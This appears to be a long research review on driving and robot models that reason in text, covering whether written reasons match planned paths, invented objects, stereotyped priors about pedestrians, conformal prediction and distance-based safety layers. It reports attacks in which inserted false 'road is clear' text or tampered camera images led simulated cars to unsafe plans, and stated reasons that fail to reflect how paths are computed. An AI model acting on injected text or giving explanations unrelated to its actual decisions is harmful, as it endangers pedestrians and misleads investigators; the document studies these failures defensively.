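For AutoVLA and ORION, removing the text moved the path more than reversing its meaning did. Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded consistently to changes of meaning. Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and action weak, but they compare it with the effect of losing all the cameras, which is a severe standard. Rewriting Alpamayo 1.5's decision moved the end of its path by 2.1 metres on average, enough to endanger someone standing at the kerb.

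The earlier tests by Cercola and colleagues and by Theodoridis and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5's text had even less influence. Nguyen and colleagues expect their figures to be too high, because the simulator's images were unfamiliar to the model and so had less influence relative to the text.

Manalu and colleagues also tested what happened when they deleted the object that a model's reasoning gave as the cause of its action. In more than 100 cases per model, they erased the object, its shadow and its reflections from every camera view and ran the model again. The new reasoning never mentioned the deleted object as if it were still there, which means the models had named those objects because they were in the picture rather than inventing them. The path did not always change with the reasoning. In one case, removing a stopped truck changed Alpamayo 1.5's stated plan from moving right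 to moving left, but the path stayed about the same.

With unedited text, Alpamayo 1.5's path went to the side named in its text in only 71 of 155 scenes, and Alpamayo R1's in only 59 of 121. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202. The measure may understate agreement for the Alpamayo models because it uses only the end of the path. If the text said the car would steer left around an obstacle on a right-hand bend, and it did, the scene would still count as a mismatch. AutoVLA's path barely responds to what its text says, so its high score is another case in which the text matches the path without influencing it.

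The written reasons still carry some information about the planned path. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAY THE SAME, ACT DIFFERENTLY*, gave a separate language model Alpamayo's reasons without the images and had it predict whether the planned path came to a stop within 6.4 seconds. It was right for 84% of 1,181 clips, compared with 76% for always predicting that the car would keep going. But the same reason can accompany very different plans. For 37% of the clips, the identical reason appeared in another clip with the opposite outcome. One sentence about keeping distance from the vehicle ahead accompanied 245 plans, which covered distances from 10 to 208 metres. Feng and colleagues also showed that tampering with the camera images can make a plan unsafe without changing a word of the written reason.

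Foutter and colleagues distinguish reasoning that improves the driving from reasoning that reflects how the model reached its decision. They tested for the second kind by checking five links in a driving model's output: whether the scene description fits the image, the justification fits the description, the manoeuvre fits the justification, and the path fits both the manoeuvre and the justification. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, all five links held in only 28% of cases after the model had learned from annotated examples. Further training that rewarded accurate paths raised this to 43%. The link between the justification and the path failed most often before this training, and the link between the image and the scene description failed most often afterwards.

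### What a false reason can do

A model's written reason for an action can mislead readers even if it had no effect on the action. Suppose a car passes too close to a man at the kerb, and the reason in its log is that he was waiting for it to pass. An engineer might conclude that the car detected him but misjudged his intention, and then spend months improving how it predicts intention. That work would not fix the problem if the planned path had simply continued at the car's recent speed, as Cercola and colleagues found with Alpamayo. An investigator might even decide that the man had given a misleading signal, which would shift blame onto him. Any model whose text agrees with its path without influencing it would produce logs like this.

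A mismatch between ORION's text and its path can be safer than a match. If the text describes a car that isn't there, a path that ignores the phantom car is safer than one that responds to it. Nguyen and colleagues accept this but describe a trade-off. Linking the path closely to the text makes the text a more accurate explanation of the driving, but it also lets errors in the text affect the driving. If the link is loose, the text is worthless as an explanation.

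Tests of Alpamayo 1.5 show that a close link between a driving model's text and the car's actions can be dangerous. Researchers placed a pedestrian near the kerb and kept inserting a statement that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in all four runs. With the pedestrian in the middle of the lane, it did so in three of four. The false statement had no effect when a stopped car was in the lane, and without any inserted text the car stopped every time. Four runs per condition is few, and the researchers wrote the false statement themselves, so the results don't show how often the model would produce one unaided.

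Alpamayo 1.5 did produce false statements of the opposite kind. On an empty suburban road, its text described animals and speed bumps that did not exist, and the car failed to finish the route in all four attempts. When the researchers inserted the statement that the road was clear, which was true in this case, the car finished every time.

The reply is also weaker when text is the planner's only source of information. A planner that works from captions can't ignore a nonexistent pedestrian in a caption, because it has no image to check. Similarly, a small model trained on a large model's labels can't distinguish made-up intentions from real ones.

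### Attempts to reduce invented content

One remedy is to collect several descriptions and keep the most typical. Long, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, had three small models write ten captions each for 300 road images. Their program turns every caption into a list of numbers $e_i$ that represents its meaning, finds the pattern that the captions share, and works out the part $r_i$ of each caption that fits this pattern. The score

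$$h_i = \lVert e_i - r_i \rVert$$

measures what is left over, and the program picks the caption with the lowest score. That caption was free of invented details 87% of the time, a 19% improvement on using the captions unfiltered. Long and colleagues had shrunk the images and increased the randomness of the output to provoke errors, so the figures don't describe normal use.

The method assumes that errors differ from one caption to the next. Kelly and colleagues found that different models tend to get the same question wrong. In one set, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while hardly any failed the other three. A shared error would look like consensus. The filter could also remove a correct caption, because if only one caption in 30 mentions a child half hidden by a van, that caption is the outlier. Long and colleagues scored captions for invented details, but a safe caption also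 has to include everyone in the scene.

If its model's confidence were reliable, a car could instead discount the model's answers when that confidence was low. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested the reliability of confidence in five models of at most 10 billion parameters by adding glare, fog, motion blur or lens smears to road images. On one set of questions about surrounding objects, glare reduced the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 42% to 30%, but the published calibration figures imply that its average confidence stayed above 90%.

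Mammen and colleagues then tried a method that strengthens the parts of the image the model already attends to, so it can't help much when the model has overlooked a pedestrian. The method raised Alpamayo 1.5's accuracy by 8 percentage points on those questions but lowered it by 4 points on questions about distance and heading, where motion between frames matters. For other models, the gains and losses varied with the task.

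Chakraborty and colleagues let the household models correct themselves. When a prompt told Llama 3 8B in general terms to stick to the objects in the room, the share of invented objects in swapped rooms fell from 39% to 19%. A prompt that named the invented objects reduced it to 17%. For Gemma 2 9B, the same two prompts reduced the share from 53% to 39% and 38%, respectively. To name the invented objects, the robot needs a dependable list of what is in the room. With such a list, it could reject any plan that mentions something else without using a language model, though this check would not stop it from turning on a shower that is in the room.

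To address reasons that don't match the path, Foutter and colleagues trained a smaller model as a critic to recognise when one of the five links fails. They then rewarded the driving model for passing the critic's checks as well as for accurate paths. All five links then held in 61% of the German scenes, up from 43% with the reward for accuracy alone, while the average path error grew by about 4%. Google's Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and did the final scoring, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases. However, its judgements matched those of the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases.

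The harder test used 66 scenes into which an image generator had inserted a sudden hazard, such as a falling cyclist or a fire on the road. The retrained model's path responded properly in 32% of scenes, and Alpamayo 1.5's in 15%. The path and the written reason both responded to the same cause in five scenes (7.6%) with the retrained model and three (4.6%) with Alpamayo 1.5, a difference that chance could easily produce. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can also pass all five checks while computing its path in a way that its written reason doesn't describe. To rule that out, someone would have to edit the retrained model's reasons and see whether the car still does the same thing.

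## How can a machine use such priors without letting them cause harm?

Engineers can limit how a model's expectations about people affect a machine, although training the model to give better reasons does not remove those expectations. They can restrict the traits a prediction uses, let a prediction slow the machine but never speed it up, make the machine ask when it is unsure, or add a controller that ignores the prediction. These limits suit slow robots that can stop quickly, but a car in traffic could hardly move without relying on some expectation about pedestrians.

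### Which traits may a prediction use?

Age and mobility aids can matter for physical reasons. Someone with a walking frame usually needs longer to cross a road. A child or a wheelchair user is lower than a standing adult, so a parked car hides them more easily. Someone with a white cane may not see an approaching car. A car that ignored all this would drive worse, just as a human driver would.

The first argument against using group labels is that the machine would have to guess many of them from appearance. A wheelchair is visible, but religion, nationality and many disabilities are not. Even if a label is correct, the person at the kerb may be very different from the group's average.

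A language model can also make a wrong inference from a relevant trait, as Qwen-3 may have done when it stopped for a "paralysed" pedestrian in only 10% of scenes. Engineers who want a car to allow more time for wheelchair users can write an explicit rule with a number that others can check.

A middle position is to use measured gait and speed instead of a label. Suppose a car expects walking speeds with a mean of $\mu_0$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_0$, and its tracker measures a speed $m$ with an error of $\sigma_m$. If both follow a bell curve, the best combined estimate is

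$$\hat v = w\,m + (1-w)\,\mu_0, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_m^2}$$

With illustrative values of 0.3 metres per second for $\sigma_0$ and 0.1 for $\sigma_m$, the measurement gets 90% of the weight. If a woman walks at 0.7 metres per second, a car that uses a prior of 1.3 for everyone estimates her speed as 0.76 after tracking her. A car that labels her "elderly" and uses a prior of 1.0 estimates 0.73. On a 10-metre road, the label changes her predicted crossing time only from 13.2 to 13.7 seconds. Before she moves, the label changes the prediction from 7.7 to 10 seconds.

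The label therefore matters most while someone is standing still, which is often when the car has to decide whether to stop. The car could instead allow everyone at the kerb enough time to cross slowly, then shorten the wait if the tracker measures a faster pace. Passengers would wait a few seconds longer, but the car would not need to guess anyone's age.

Measured movement can't replace every trait, though, because it doesn't show that a person can't see the car or that a child standing still may suddenly run. In these cases, an explicit rule tied to something visible, such as a white cane or a person's height, is easier to defend than a label passed to a language model.

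### Removing labels or keeping them

The simplest protection against stereotyped predictions is to delete group labels before the model makes a decision. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) calls this "fairness through unawareness". This approach also requires deleting proxies, details that reveal the group indirectly, such as a headscarf.

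In Yoldas and colleagues' tests of pedestrian yielding, the models yielded more often on average when the text gave no personal details or when the model judged a trait "unclear". Mistral, however, yielded slightly less often when the text gave no gender. Yoldas and colleagues suggest filtering labels out of captions or adjusting a model's internal activations to weaken the bias, but they tested neither.

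A caption filter helps only if the planner works from text, and it can remove too much. If it deletes "wheelchair" along with "Muslim", the planner loses the one detail relevant to how much time the person needs.

Deleting labels everywhere would also prevent auditors from finding disparities, because they have to compare results by group. GPT-4o's refusal to name people's gender or ethnicity already blocked part of the yielding study. Yoldas and colleagues conclude that auditors may have to bypass such protections.

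The conflict mostly disappears if the live system and the audit use different data. A manufacturer can remove labels from the data the car's planner receives and keep them in a separate test set. That set could use data from volunteers who have stated their own traits, so that nobody has to guess and record the religion or health of passers-by.

### Letting a prior add caution but never remove it

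A stricter design lets a prior slow the machine but never speed it up. If $v_0$ is the speed that a planner would choose without the language model's expectation and $v_{\text{text}}$ is the speed it would choose with it, the machine travels at

$$v = \min(v_0,\; v_{\text{text}})$$

For a yes-or-no decision, the car stops if the model's answer to either version is to stop. If this rule were applied to Qwen-3's answers with and without the description, the car would stop for a "paralysed" pedestrian in at least 92% of scenes instead of 10%. The rule would also correct Mistral's lower yield rate when the text gives no gender, but only if the planner also checked a version that gives one.

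The rule limits only the prior, so if a man at the kerb waves the car through, the car may reasonably treat that as evidence about him and proceed. Separating the prior from such evidence is easy when a language model supplies the prior as a separate number, but a vision-language-action model mixes its prior with its visual input. For such a model, engineers would have to run a second planner without a language model and have the car follow the slower of the two plans.

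The protection also depends on how good that second planner is. If its detector misses a child, the rule helps only if the language model detects the child.

The most obvious drawback of always using the more cautious of two estimates is needless stops. This rule overestimates the risk on average, even if neither estimate is biased. Suppose the true chance that a pedestrian will cross is 0.20. The planner's own estimate is 0.20, and the language model's is equally likely to be 0.10 or 0.30. The car then uses 0.20 half the time and 0.30 the other half, for an average of 0.25.

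Adding more sources of warnings makes needless stops more common. Five independent sources that each give a false warning in 2% of encounters would together stop the machine needlessly in about 10%. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day. If all 100 were needless stops, they might injure nobody, but hospital staff could soon lose patience and switch the feature off.

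Stopping can itself cause harm. A car that brakes hard for a pedestrian who isn't there may be hit from behind, and a robot that halts in a hospital doorway may block a patient's bed.

The caution-only rule can also let a robot act on stereotypes, because keeping away from someone looks like caution. In the audit by Azeem and colleagues, GPT-3.5 predicted that an autistic person would want a robot to stay far away, and Mistral 7B predicted the same for Jewish people. A robot under this rule would follow both predictions. A hospital robot that kept its distance from autistic patients might fail to bring them water.

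The rule therefore works better for a car approaching a crossing, where the person benefits from the extra caution, than for a robot whose job is to serve people. A service robot could keep one default distance from everyone and change it when a person asks.

### Asking when the prediction is uncertain

A robot that can talk has another option, which is to ask. The difficulty is deciding when, because a language model's stated confidence may be too high. *Conformal prediction* uses past cases to convert a model's confidence into a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 85%. It works as follows:

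1. Engineers collect *n* calibration cases for which they know the right answer and which played no part in training the model.
2. For each case, they calculate a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right answer, so a high score means that the model did badly.
3. They sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$, where ε is the error rate they will accept. This score is the threshold $\hat q$.
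4. In a new case, the robot keeps every answer in which the model's confidence is at least $1-\hat q$.

With 400 calibration cases and an accepted error rate of 15%, the threshold is the 341st score. A new case drawn from the same mix is equally likely to fall at any of the 401 possible ranks, so its score has a 341/401, or 85%, chance of being within the threshold. If $\hat q$ is 0.8, the robot keeps every answer with a confidence of at least 0.2. In the spilled-drink example, where the language model gave the sponge 0.5 and the fresh can 0.3, the robot would keep both and ask which one the person wanted.

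The guarantee holds no matter how poor the language model is. A poor model produces larger sets, so a mistaken prior makes the machine ask more questions rather than take more wrong actions.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to robots in a system called KnowNo. A language model writes four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. If only one option passes the threshold, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks for help. For example, if a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter, the robot should ask which one.

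The basic guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. Ren and colleagues wanted to be 99% sure that their particular 400 cases would give the promised success rate. Their formula then requires a robot with an 85% target to aim for about 89%.

A year later, *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham et al., 2024) adapted the approach to predict what a person intends. The robot asks only if the possible intentions call for different actions. If it can't tell whether someone is sorting "vegetables" or "produce", it doesn't need to ask, because both go in the same bin. The method also lets engineers limit how often the robot asks.

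| Test | Target | Correct plans without asking | Correct plans with asking | Share of tasks in which the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen robot (Ren and colleagues) | 85% | 62% | 87% | 67% |
| Sorting toy food by preference (Ren and colleagues) | 75% | 41% | 76% | 92% |
| Sharing narrow hallways, simulated (Lidard and colleagues) | 85% | 59% | 86% | 27% |
| Sorting household objects with GPT-4V (Lidard and colleagues) | 75% | 58% | 76% | 87% |

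Every test met its target, but most did so by having the robot ask questions in most tasks. In the hallway test, KnowNo had almost the same success rate as the newer method but asked in 58% of runs, compared with 27% for the newer method. The hallway predictor was trained on 10,000 simulated scenarios, while GPT-4V guessed people's sorting rules zero-shot. The 87% in the last row suggests that GPT-4V's prior about what people wanted was too weak to act on alone. In the hallways, better predictors cut the share of runs with questions to 4% and then to zero, so current models might need to ask far less.

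KnowNo also worked with text-davinci-003, the model in which the robot audit found many stereotypes. That model favoured options D and E whatever they contained. The planner still chose correctly in 87% of kitchen tasks, but it would have had to ask for help in 86% of them.

The guarantee covers only the choice of plan, not its execution. The kitchen robot had a correct plan in 87% of tasks but completed only 76%. Ren and colleagues also assume that the text describes the scene correctly and that the person answers truthfully. A caption that mentions a visitor who isn't there would violate the first assumption. The tests posed little danger to people because the other driver in the hallways was simulated and the sorting robot worked in a separate area from the person.

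A car can't ask a pedestrian what they intend and wait for the answer, but it can plan for every action in the set of predicted actions, slowing down whenever the set includes "cross". With 95% coverage, though, the set would omit the true action for about 50 of every 1,000 pedestrians, which is far too many if nothing else protects them.

### People whom the guarantee can miss

The stated frequency is an average over everyone. If group $g$ makes up a share $s_g$ of the cases and the set contains the true action for a share $c_g$ of that group, then

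$$\text{overall coverage} = \sum_g s_g\, c_g$$

If 5% of the people a robot meets use wheelchairs, its prediction sets could be wrong for every wheelchair user and still reach 95% overall coverage, as long as they are right for everyone else (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 95%). A less extreme failure is harder to notice. Coverage of 50% for wheelchair users and 97.4% for everyone else also gives about 95% overall.

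A guarantee for each individual would solve this, but Cresswell and colleagues note that mathematicians have proved it impossible without assumptions about the data. Engineers usually instead calibrate a separate threshold for each group they specify in advance. The robot must then identify each person's group, which conflicts with deleting labels. Grouping people by visible wheelchair use is less of a problem than grouping them by ethnicity, and engineers could also define the groups by something measured, such as speed or height.

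Small groups are the harder problem because 95% coverage requires at least 19 calibration cases from each group. With 18, step 3 requires the 19th score, which doesn't exist, so the robot has to keep every answer. If 5% of people use wheelchairs, 400 calibration cases would include about 20 wheelchair users, and their threshold would depend entirely on the one whose behaviour the model predicted worst. At 99.99% coverage, the minimum rises to 9,999 cases, so finding enough wheelchair users would require recording about 200,000 people.

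An audit is limited by the same shortage of data, so it can rule out less for smaller groups. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) describes how to calculate a lower limit on coverage for many subgroups at once. In an example with 4,000 cases and an overall target of 90%, the method could establish with 95% confidence that coverage was at least 83.0% in every wide slice of the data, but only 80.2% in every slice half as wide.

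Equal coverage can also lead to unequal results. Cresswell and colleagues gave people sets of possible answers to help with classification tasks. The sets helped more with some groups in the data than with others, and equalising coverage widened the gap. When a model does worse on a group, it needs larger sets to reach the same coverage, and larger sets are less useful. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) similarly treats equal coverage as a property of the tool that doesn't ensure fair outcomes.

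Cresswell and colleagues recommend making the sets equally large instead. That may suit advice to a doctor, but it is a poor way to avoid collisions. A wheelchair user who gets larger sets has to answer more questions or watch the robot stop more often, while one who gets sets of the usual size is more likely to do something the robot hasn't planned for. The second error is worse, and the better remedy for the first is to train the model on more data about wheelchair users.

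### A safety layer that ignores the prediction

Factory robots have long used a simpler method. A separate controller measures the distance to the nearest person and stops the robot before that person could reach it, whatever anyone expects the person to do. The distance it has to maintain is the *protective separation distance*. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066:

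$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

$S_h$ is how far the person can move while the robot reacts and stops. $S_r$ is how far the robot travels while it reacts, and $S_s$ is how far it travels while stopping. $C$ is how far a hand or other body part can get into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in measuring the person's and the robot's positions.

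If the controller can't measure the person's speed, it assumes 1.6 metres per second. A robot that takes 0.4 seconds to react and stop must allow 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres for the person's movement. If the robot is approaching at 0.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes evenly over the other 0.3, it travels 0.05 metres before braking and 0.075 metres while braking. The total is about 0.77 metres before any allowance for a reaching hand or sensor error. The real robot in *Safe physical HRI* (2019) took 0.53 seconds to react and stop, so the person's movement accounted for 0.85 metres.

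The formula does not depend on the person's age, group or apparent intention. But its assumed speed of 1.6 metres per second is itself a prior about people, and someone running would exceed it. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025), the assumed speed rises to 2.0 metres per second at distances under 0.5 metres, where a quick reach matters more than walking. Unlike a prior inside a language model, this one is the same for everybody, and anyone can look it up.

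The caution-only rule wastes time because the robot slows or stops for people who were never going to touch it. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose a smaller distance for things that are not human, such as automated carts, which they would identify with thermal cameras. This breaks the rule because a classification reduces protection. Clothing weakens the heat signal, so the system could mistake a well-covered worker for a cart, which can't happen if the controller treats every object as a person.

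Better tracking can save time without this risk. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes controllers that continuously measure a person's pose and calculate everywhere the body could reach before the robot stops. These let the robot keep working with someone about 0.2 metres away. Bricher and Müller used cameras and neural networks to locate people and adjusted the robot's speed according to their distance from it, which cut the time for a screwing task by up to 15%. Their work is a feasibility study, and the system has no safety certificate.

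The reasoning behind these rules applies to more robots than the rules legally cover. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates ISO/TS 15066. But the standard's first part, for robot manufacturers, excludes the robots most likely to need a language model's guesses about people: healthcare robots, household products and service robots that interact with the public.

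### Learned predictions inside the safety layer

Some researchers are now putting a learned prediction back into the safety layer and using conformal prediction to limit its errors. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) does this with a controller called SARA shield. Before each movement, the controller plans the next step followed by a complete stop. It allows the step only if no part of the person could touch the robot before the stop is complete. Otherwise, the robot carries out the last stop that passed this check.

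The original controller assumes that a person can move at 2.0 metres per second in any direction. Thumm and colleagues replaced this assumption with a neural network that predicts where 13 body joints will be over the next 0.4 seconds. They trained it on recordings of human movement, not text. They used conformal prediction to put a sphere around each predicted joint position, large enough to contain the real joint 99.99% of the time.

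They then took the cases where the prediction had failed and replayed them in simulation at 265 billion random positions around a robot. The table compares this with the standard assumption and two variants. The last column is an upper limit at 99.999% confidence, so it is above zero even where no contact occurred.

| How the controller predicts movement | Typical volume it keeps clear (m³) | Simulated contacts | Upper limit on dangerous failures per hour |
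|---|---|---|---|
| Standard speed assumption | 0.686 | 0 | 0.00000016 |
| Neural network, separate threshold for each joint and moment | 0.090 | 4 | 0.00000095 |
| Neural network, one threshold for the whole movement | 0.413 | 0 | 0.00000002 |
| Neural network without conformal prediction | 0.011 | 24,722 | 0.016 |

The main version kept clear a volume 7.6 times smaller than the standard assumption requires, and stayed just below the limit of one dangerous failure per million hours that collaborative robots commonly have to meet. Without conformal prediction, the limit it could meet was about one failure every 62 hours. A safety layer therefore cannot safely rely on a model's own estimate of its uncertainty, even when the model has trained on real movement.

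These figures depend heavily on who was in the data. The researchers trained the network on five people, calibrated its thresholds on half of a sixth person's recordings, and tested it on a seventh. They also removed movements faster than 2.0 metres per second, which would include sudden lunges. The guarantee holds only if new people move like the person used for calibration, and the test does not show that it would hold for a wheelchair user or someone with a tremor.

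When a monitor detects an unfamiliar pose, the system keeps using its earlier prediction for a while instead of stopping at once. Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover these reused predictions. They also say that meeting the failure limit is not enough for certification, partly because the system has no backup hardware. In every test on a real robot arm, the arm stopped before the person could reach it, but they do not say how many tests they ran. *CRISP* (2026) describes another conformal method for predicting body movement, designed to work with any prediction model.

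### Why a car needs some prior

A car can't use the factory rule, because pedestrians are too close and cars take too long to stop. Someone standing one metre from the lane and walking at 1.6 metres per second can reach it in 0.63 seconds. If the car takes half a second to react, it has 0.13 seconds left to brake. Hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, slows it by only about 3 km/h in that time. To be sure of stopping before any such pedestrian could reach its lane, the car would have to pass them at about 3 km/h, which is slower than they could walk.

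At 50 km/h, the same car needs about 2.5 seconds to stop, and a pedestrian can walk 4 metres in that time. If the car assumed that anyone might step into the road, it would have to slow down for everyone within 4 metres of its lane, which on a city street means nearly everyone on the pavement. To travel at a normal speed, it has to assume that most of these people will stay where they are.

Engineers can still choose where that assumption comes from. For example, they could use recordings to set a minimum. If 10% of people recorded standing at a certain kind of kerb go on to cross, no description of a pedestrian there may lower the car's estimate that they will cross below 0.10 before the car has observed what they do. A language model could raise the estimate, for example because school has just finished. The car would then use the pedestrian's movement to update the estimate by Bayes' rule,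 as in the braking example.

This keeps the car moving and stops a label from making it drive less carefully. It does not solve the problem of small groups. If the recordings include few wheelchair users, the 10% figure mostly describes other people.

### Combining the layers

Because each of these protections can fail, Azeem and colleagues recommend using several together, an approach safety engineers call the Swiss cheese model. Each layer has holes, like a slice of cheese, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. For a robot, the layers could be a filter on labels, a limit on what the language model may change, a requirement that the robot ask when it is unsure, and a controller that monitors distance.

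The benefit of a second layer depends on it failing for different reasons than the first. Two layers that each miss a person 1% of the time would both miss the same person 0.01% of the time if their errors were independent. If half of the first layer's misses have a cause that also makes the second layer miss, such as glare in a shared camera, both fail about 0.5% of the time, or 50 times as often. A distance sensor that doesn't use the language model's camera therefore adds more protection than a second language model that checks the first.

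The corridor robot G2-Nav comes closest to a tested combination, with bounded scores from a vision-language model and a laser-based safety layer. Its supervisor never had to prevent a collision. KnowNo's tests did not include a distance-based safety layer of this kind, and Thumm and colleagues tested a safety layer without a language model.

A distance monitor also can't detect harms that involve no contact, such as a robot always serving one patient last or a patrol robot calling the police because of someone's nationality. Only the limits on the prediction itself and audits of the results by group address these harms.

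Azeem and colleagues suggest approving robots only for settings in which they have passed safety tests. A robot tested only around standing adults in a warehouse would then need new tests with wheelchair users before it could work on a hospital ward. If it failed, it would stay off the ward until its developers had found and fixed the cause.

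## How can such priors be tested in simulation?

Robots and cars usually undergo their first safety tests in simulation, where nobody gets hurt and the same scenario, such as a pedestrian stepping off a kerb, can be repeated many times. Simulation can isolate the effect of a prior better than tests on a real street can, but the result depends on how the simulated people behave. If a language model controls them, they may behave just as the tested model predicts.

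### What each kind of simulation can show

The easiest tests to run ask a model questions about still images or written scenes, as Yoldas and colleagues did to measure yielding. Researchers can run hundreds of thousands of cases and change one word at a time, so they can detect even a small effect of a label. But a model's answers may not match the motion it plans. Alpamayo's written reasoning often called for braking when its planned path hardly slowed the vehicle.

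In replay, the tested car drives through recorded traffic while everyone else follows the path they took that day. *DriveE2E* (2025) does this with 800 scenarios from 15 urban junctions. Because the recordings are of real people, an engineer can check a prediction about them against what they did. Replay can't show how they would have responded to a different car. If a woman crossed because the original driver stopped for her, she will cross in the replay even if the tested car keeps going. Replay also can't measure how long a car makes people wait, because they set off at the recorded moment whatever the car does.

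Recordings also contain the original driver's judgement, as in the crossing tests. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, found that a planner they had trained on recordings slowed down partly because its inputs included the car's acceleration, which showed that the human driver had already begun to brake. They discovered this by changing the acceleration input while keeping the camera frames fixed.

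In closed-loop simulation, the car's own choices determine what it faces next, so small errors can build up. Zhu and colleagues trained the planner further to raise its score on fixed scenes, which rose from 0.698 to 0.809. But in closed-loop simulation, its success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1% and its collision rate rose from 4.4% to 12.2%. The score covered the whole planned path, but a car drives only the first part before it plans again, so a slight speed error in that part recurs with every new plan. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that older scores on fixed scenes have almost no correlation with closed-loop results.

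Closed-loop tests do not always include people who react to the car. In Zhu and colleagues' test, the other road users followed recorded paths. The simulated people must react for a test to show whether a prior makes the car wait too long, creep forward or frighten someone back onto the kerb.

### A test of the prior

A test that isolates a prior about people could have four steps:

1. **Run the same system with and without its language component.** If a planner takes a probability from a language model, engineers can replace it with a figure measured from recordings, such as the share of people at that kind of kerb who cross. Leaving the number out would be unfair, because a car needs some prior. Both versions should also brake needlessly about equally often, or the one that brakes more for everybody will look safer.
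2. **Place counterfactual pairs of pedestrians in identical motion.** A simulator can give a child and an adult the same steps on the same kerb, which is hard to arrange with photographs. A script has to fix those steps until the car has responded, because a pedestrian who reacts would move differently as soon as the car did. A further run should use each group's real movement, since a wheelchair user doesn't move like someone on foot.
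3. **Vary the strength of the visual evidence.** Engineers can move the pedestrian further away, darken the scene or park a van in front of them.
4. **Score the results by group.** The scores should cover collisions, needless braking, waiting time and the smallest time to collision. Time to collision is the distance between car and pedestrian divided by the speed at which it is shrinking, so a car 20 metres away and closing at 10 metres per second has two seconds.

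A vision-language-action model cannot be tested with its language component removed, because that component is not separate from the rest of the model. The nearest substitute is to compare it with a planner that has no language model and was trained on the same driving data. Swapping the model's written reasoning, as Nguyen and colleagues did, does not remove what it learned about people.

The third step matters because a prior has little influence when the evidence is strong, as in the braking example, so a test with only clear daylight views could miss its effect. If the gap between two groups is as wide in clear views as in unclear ones, the model is probably not using what the camera records.

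Every scene also needs a version without the hazard. Cercola and colleagues ran their closed-loop scenes with and without a stopped vehicle inserted. Alpamayo 1.5 had a frontal collision in about four in five runs with the vehicle and about one in four without it, so only the difference of 54 percentage points is due to the vehicle.

Control scenes can also reveal needless caution. Luo and colleagues paired their hidden-pedestrian scenes with control scenes that required no braking. The LAW planner, which barely moved before its training, still braked needlessly in every control scene after it. AutoVLA's rate of needless braking was 12.8% after open-loop training.

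Standard scores can hide the harm from needless braking. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) defines an "at fault" score that leaves out cases where another vehicle comes too close from behind, which needless braking can cause. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) reports that its model and Alpamayo 1.5 both had at-fault close encounters in 11% of runs, but that the rates for all close encounters were 41% and 37%, respectively.

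Detecting rare failures requires many runs. *Pedestrian-Aware LLM-Driven Behavioral Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) ran each scenario 50 times with different pedestrian movements. A car that hits nobody in 50 runs could still have a true collision rate of nearly 6%.

### Late predictions

At 50 km/h, a half-second delay in braking adds about 7 metres of travel. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared from that speed stops in 13.8 metres, so it just avoids hitting a pedestrian 14 metres away. If it starts braking half a second later, it has about 7 metres left and hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h.

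A simulator can hide the delay while a language model computes its answer. CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, has a mode in which the simulated world pauses until the controller answers. In that mode, the step-by-step answers that took up to 3.8 seconds in Li and colleagues' crossing test would take no simulated time. A fair test keeps simulated time running while the model computes, and runs the model at the speed it would have on the car's hardware.

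### Calibration

A braking decision depends on the predicted probability as well as on which outcome the model thinks likelier. A model is *calibrated* if events to which it gives a probability of 10% happen 10% of the time. Suppose a model predicts whether 1,000 pedestrians will cross:

| Predicted probability | Pedestrians | Number who crossed | Share who crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 600 | 60 | 0.10 |
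| 0.30 | 300 | 120 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 |

The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between prediction and outcome, weighted by the number of pedestrians:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{predicted}_b - \text{observed}_b \rvert = 0.6(0) + 0.3(0.1) + 0.1(0.1) = 0.04$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of pedestrians in row *b* and $N$ is the total. Calibration has to be checked for each group, because a row that looks perfect overall can be wrong for the groups in it. Suppose the first row contains 500 adults, of whom 35 crossed, and 100 children, of whom 25 crossed. The true rates are then 7% for adults and 25% for children, and a car that slows down only when the predicted probability of crossing is above 15% would not slow for these children.

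Good calibration is also not enough. A model that gave everyone a probability of 0.24, the overall share who crossed, would have zero calibration error but couldn't distinguish people who crossed from those who didn't. A measure such as AUC would detect this failure.

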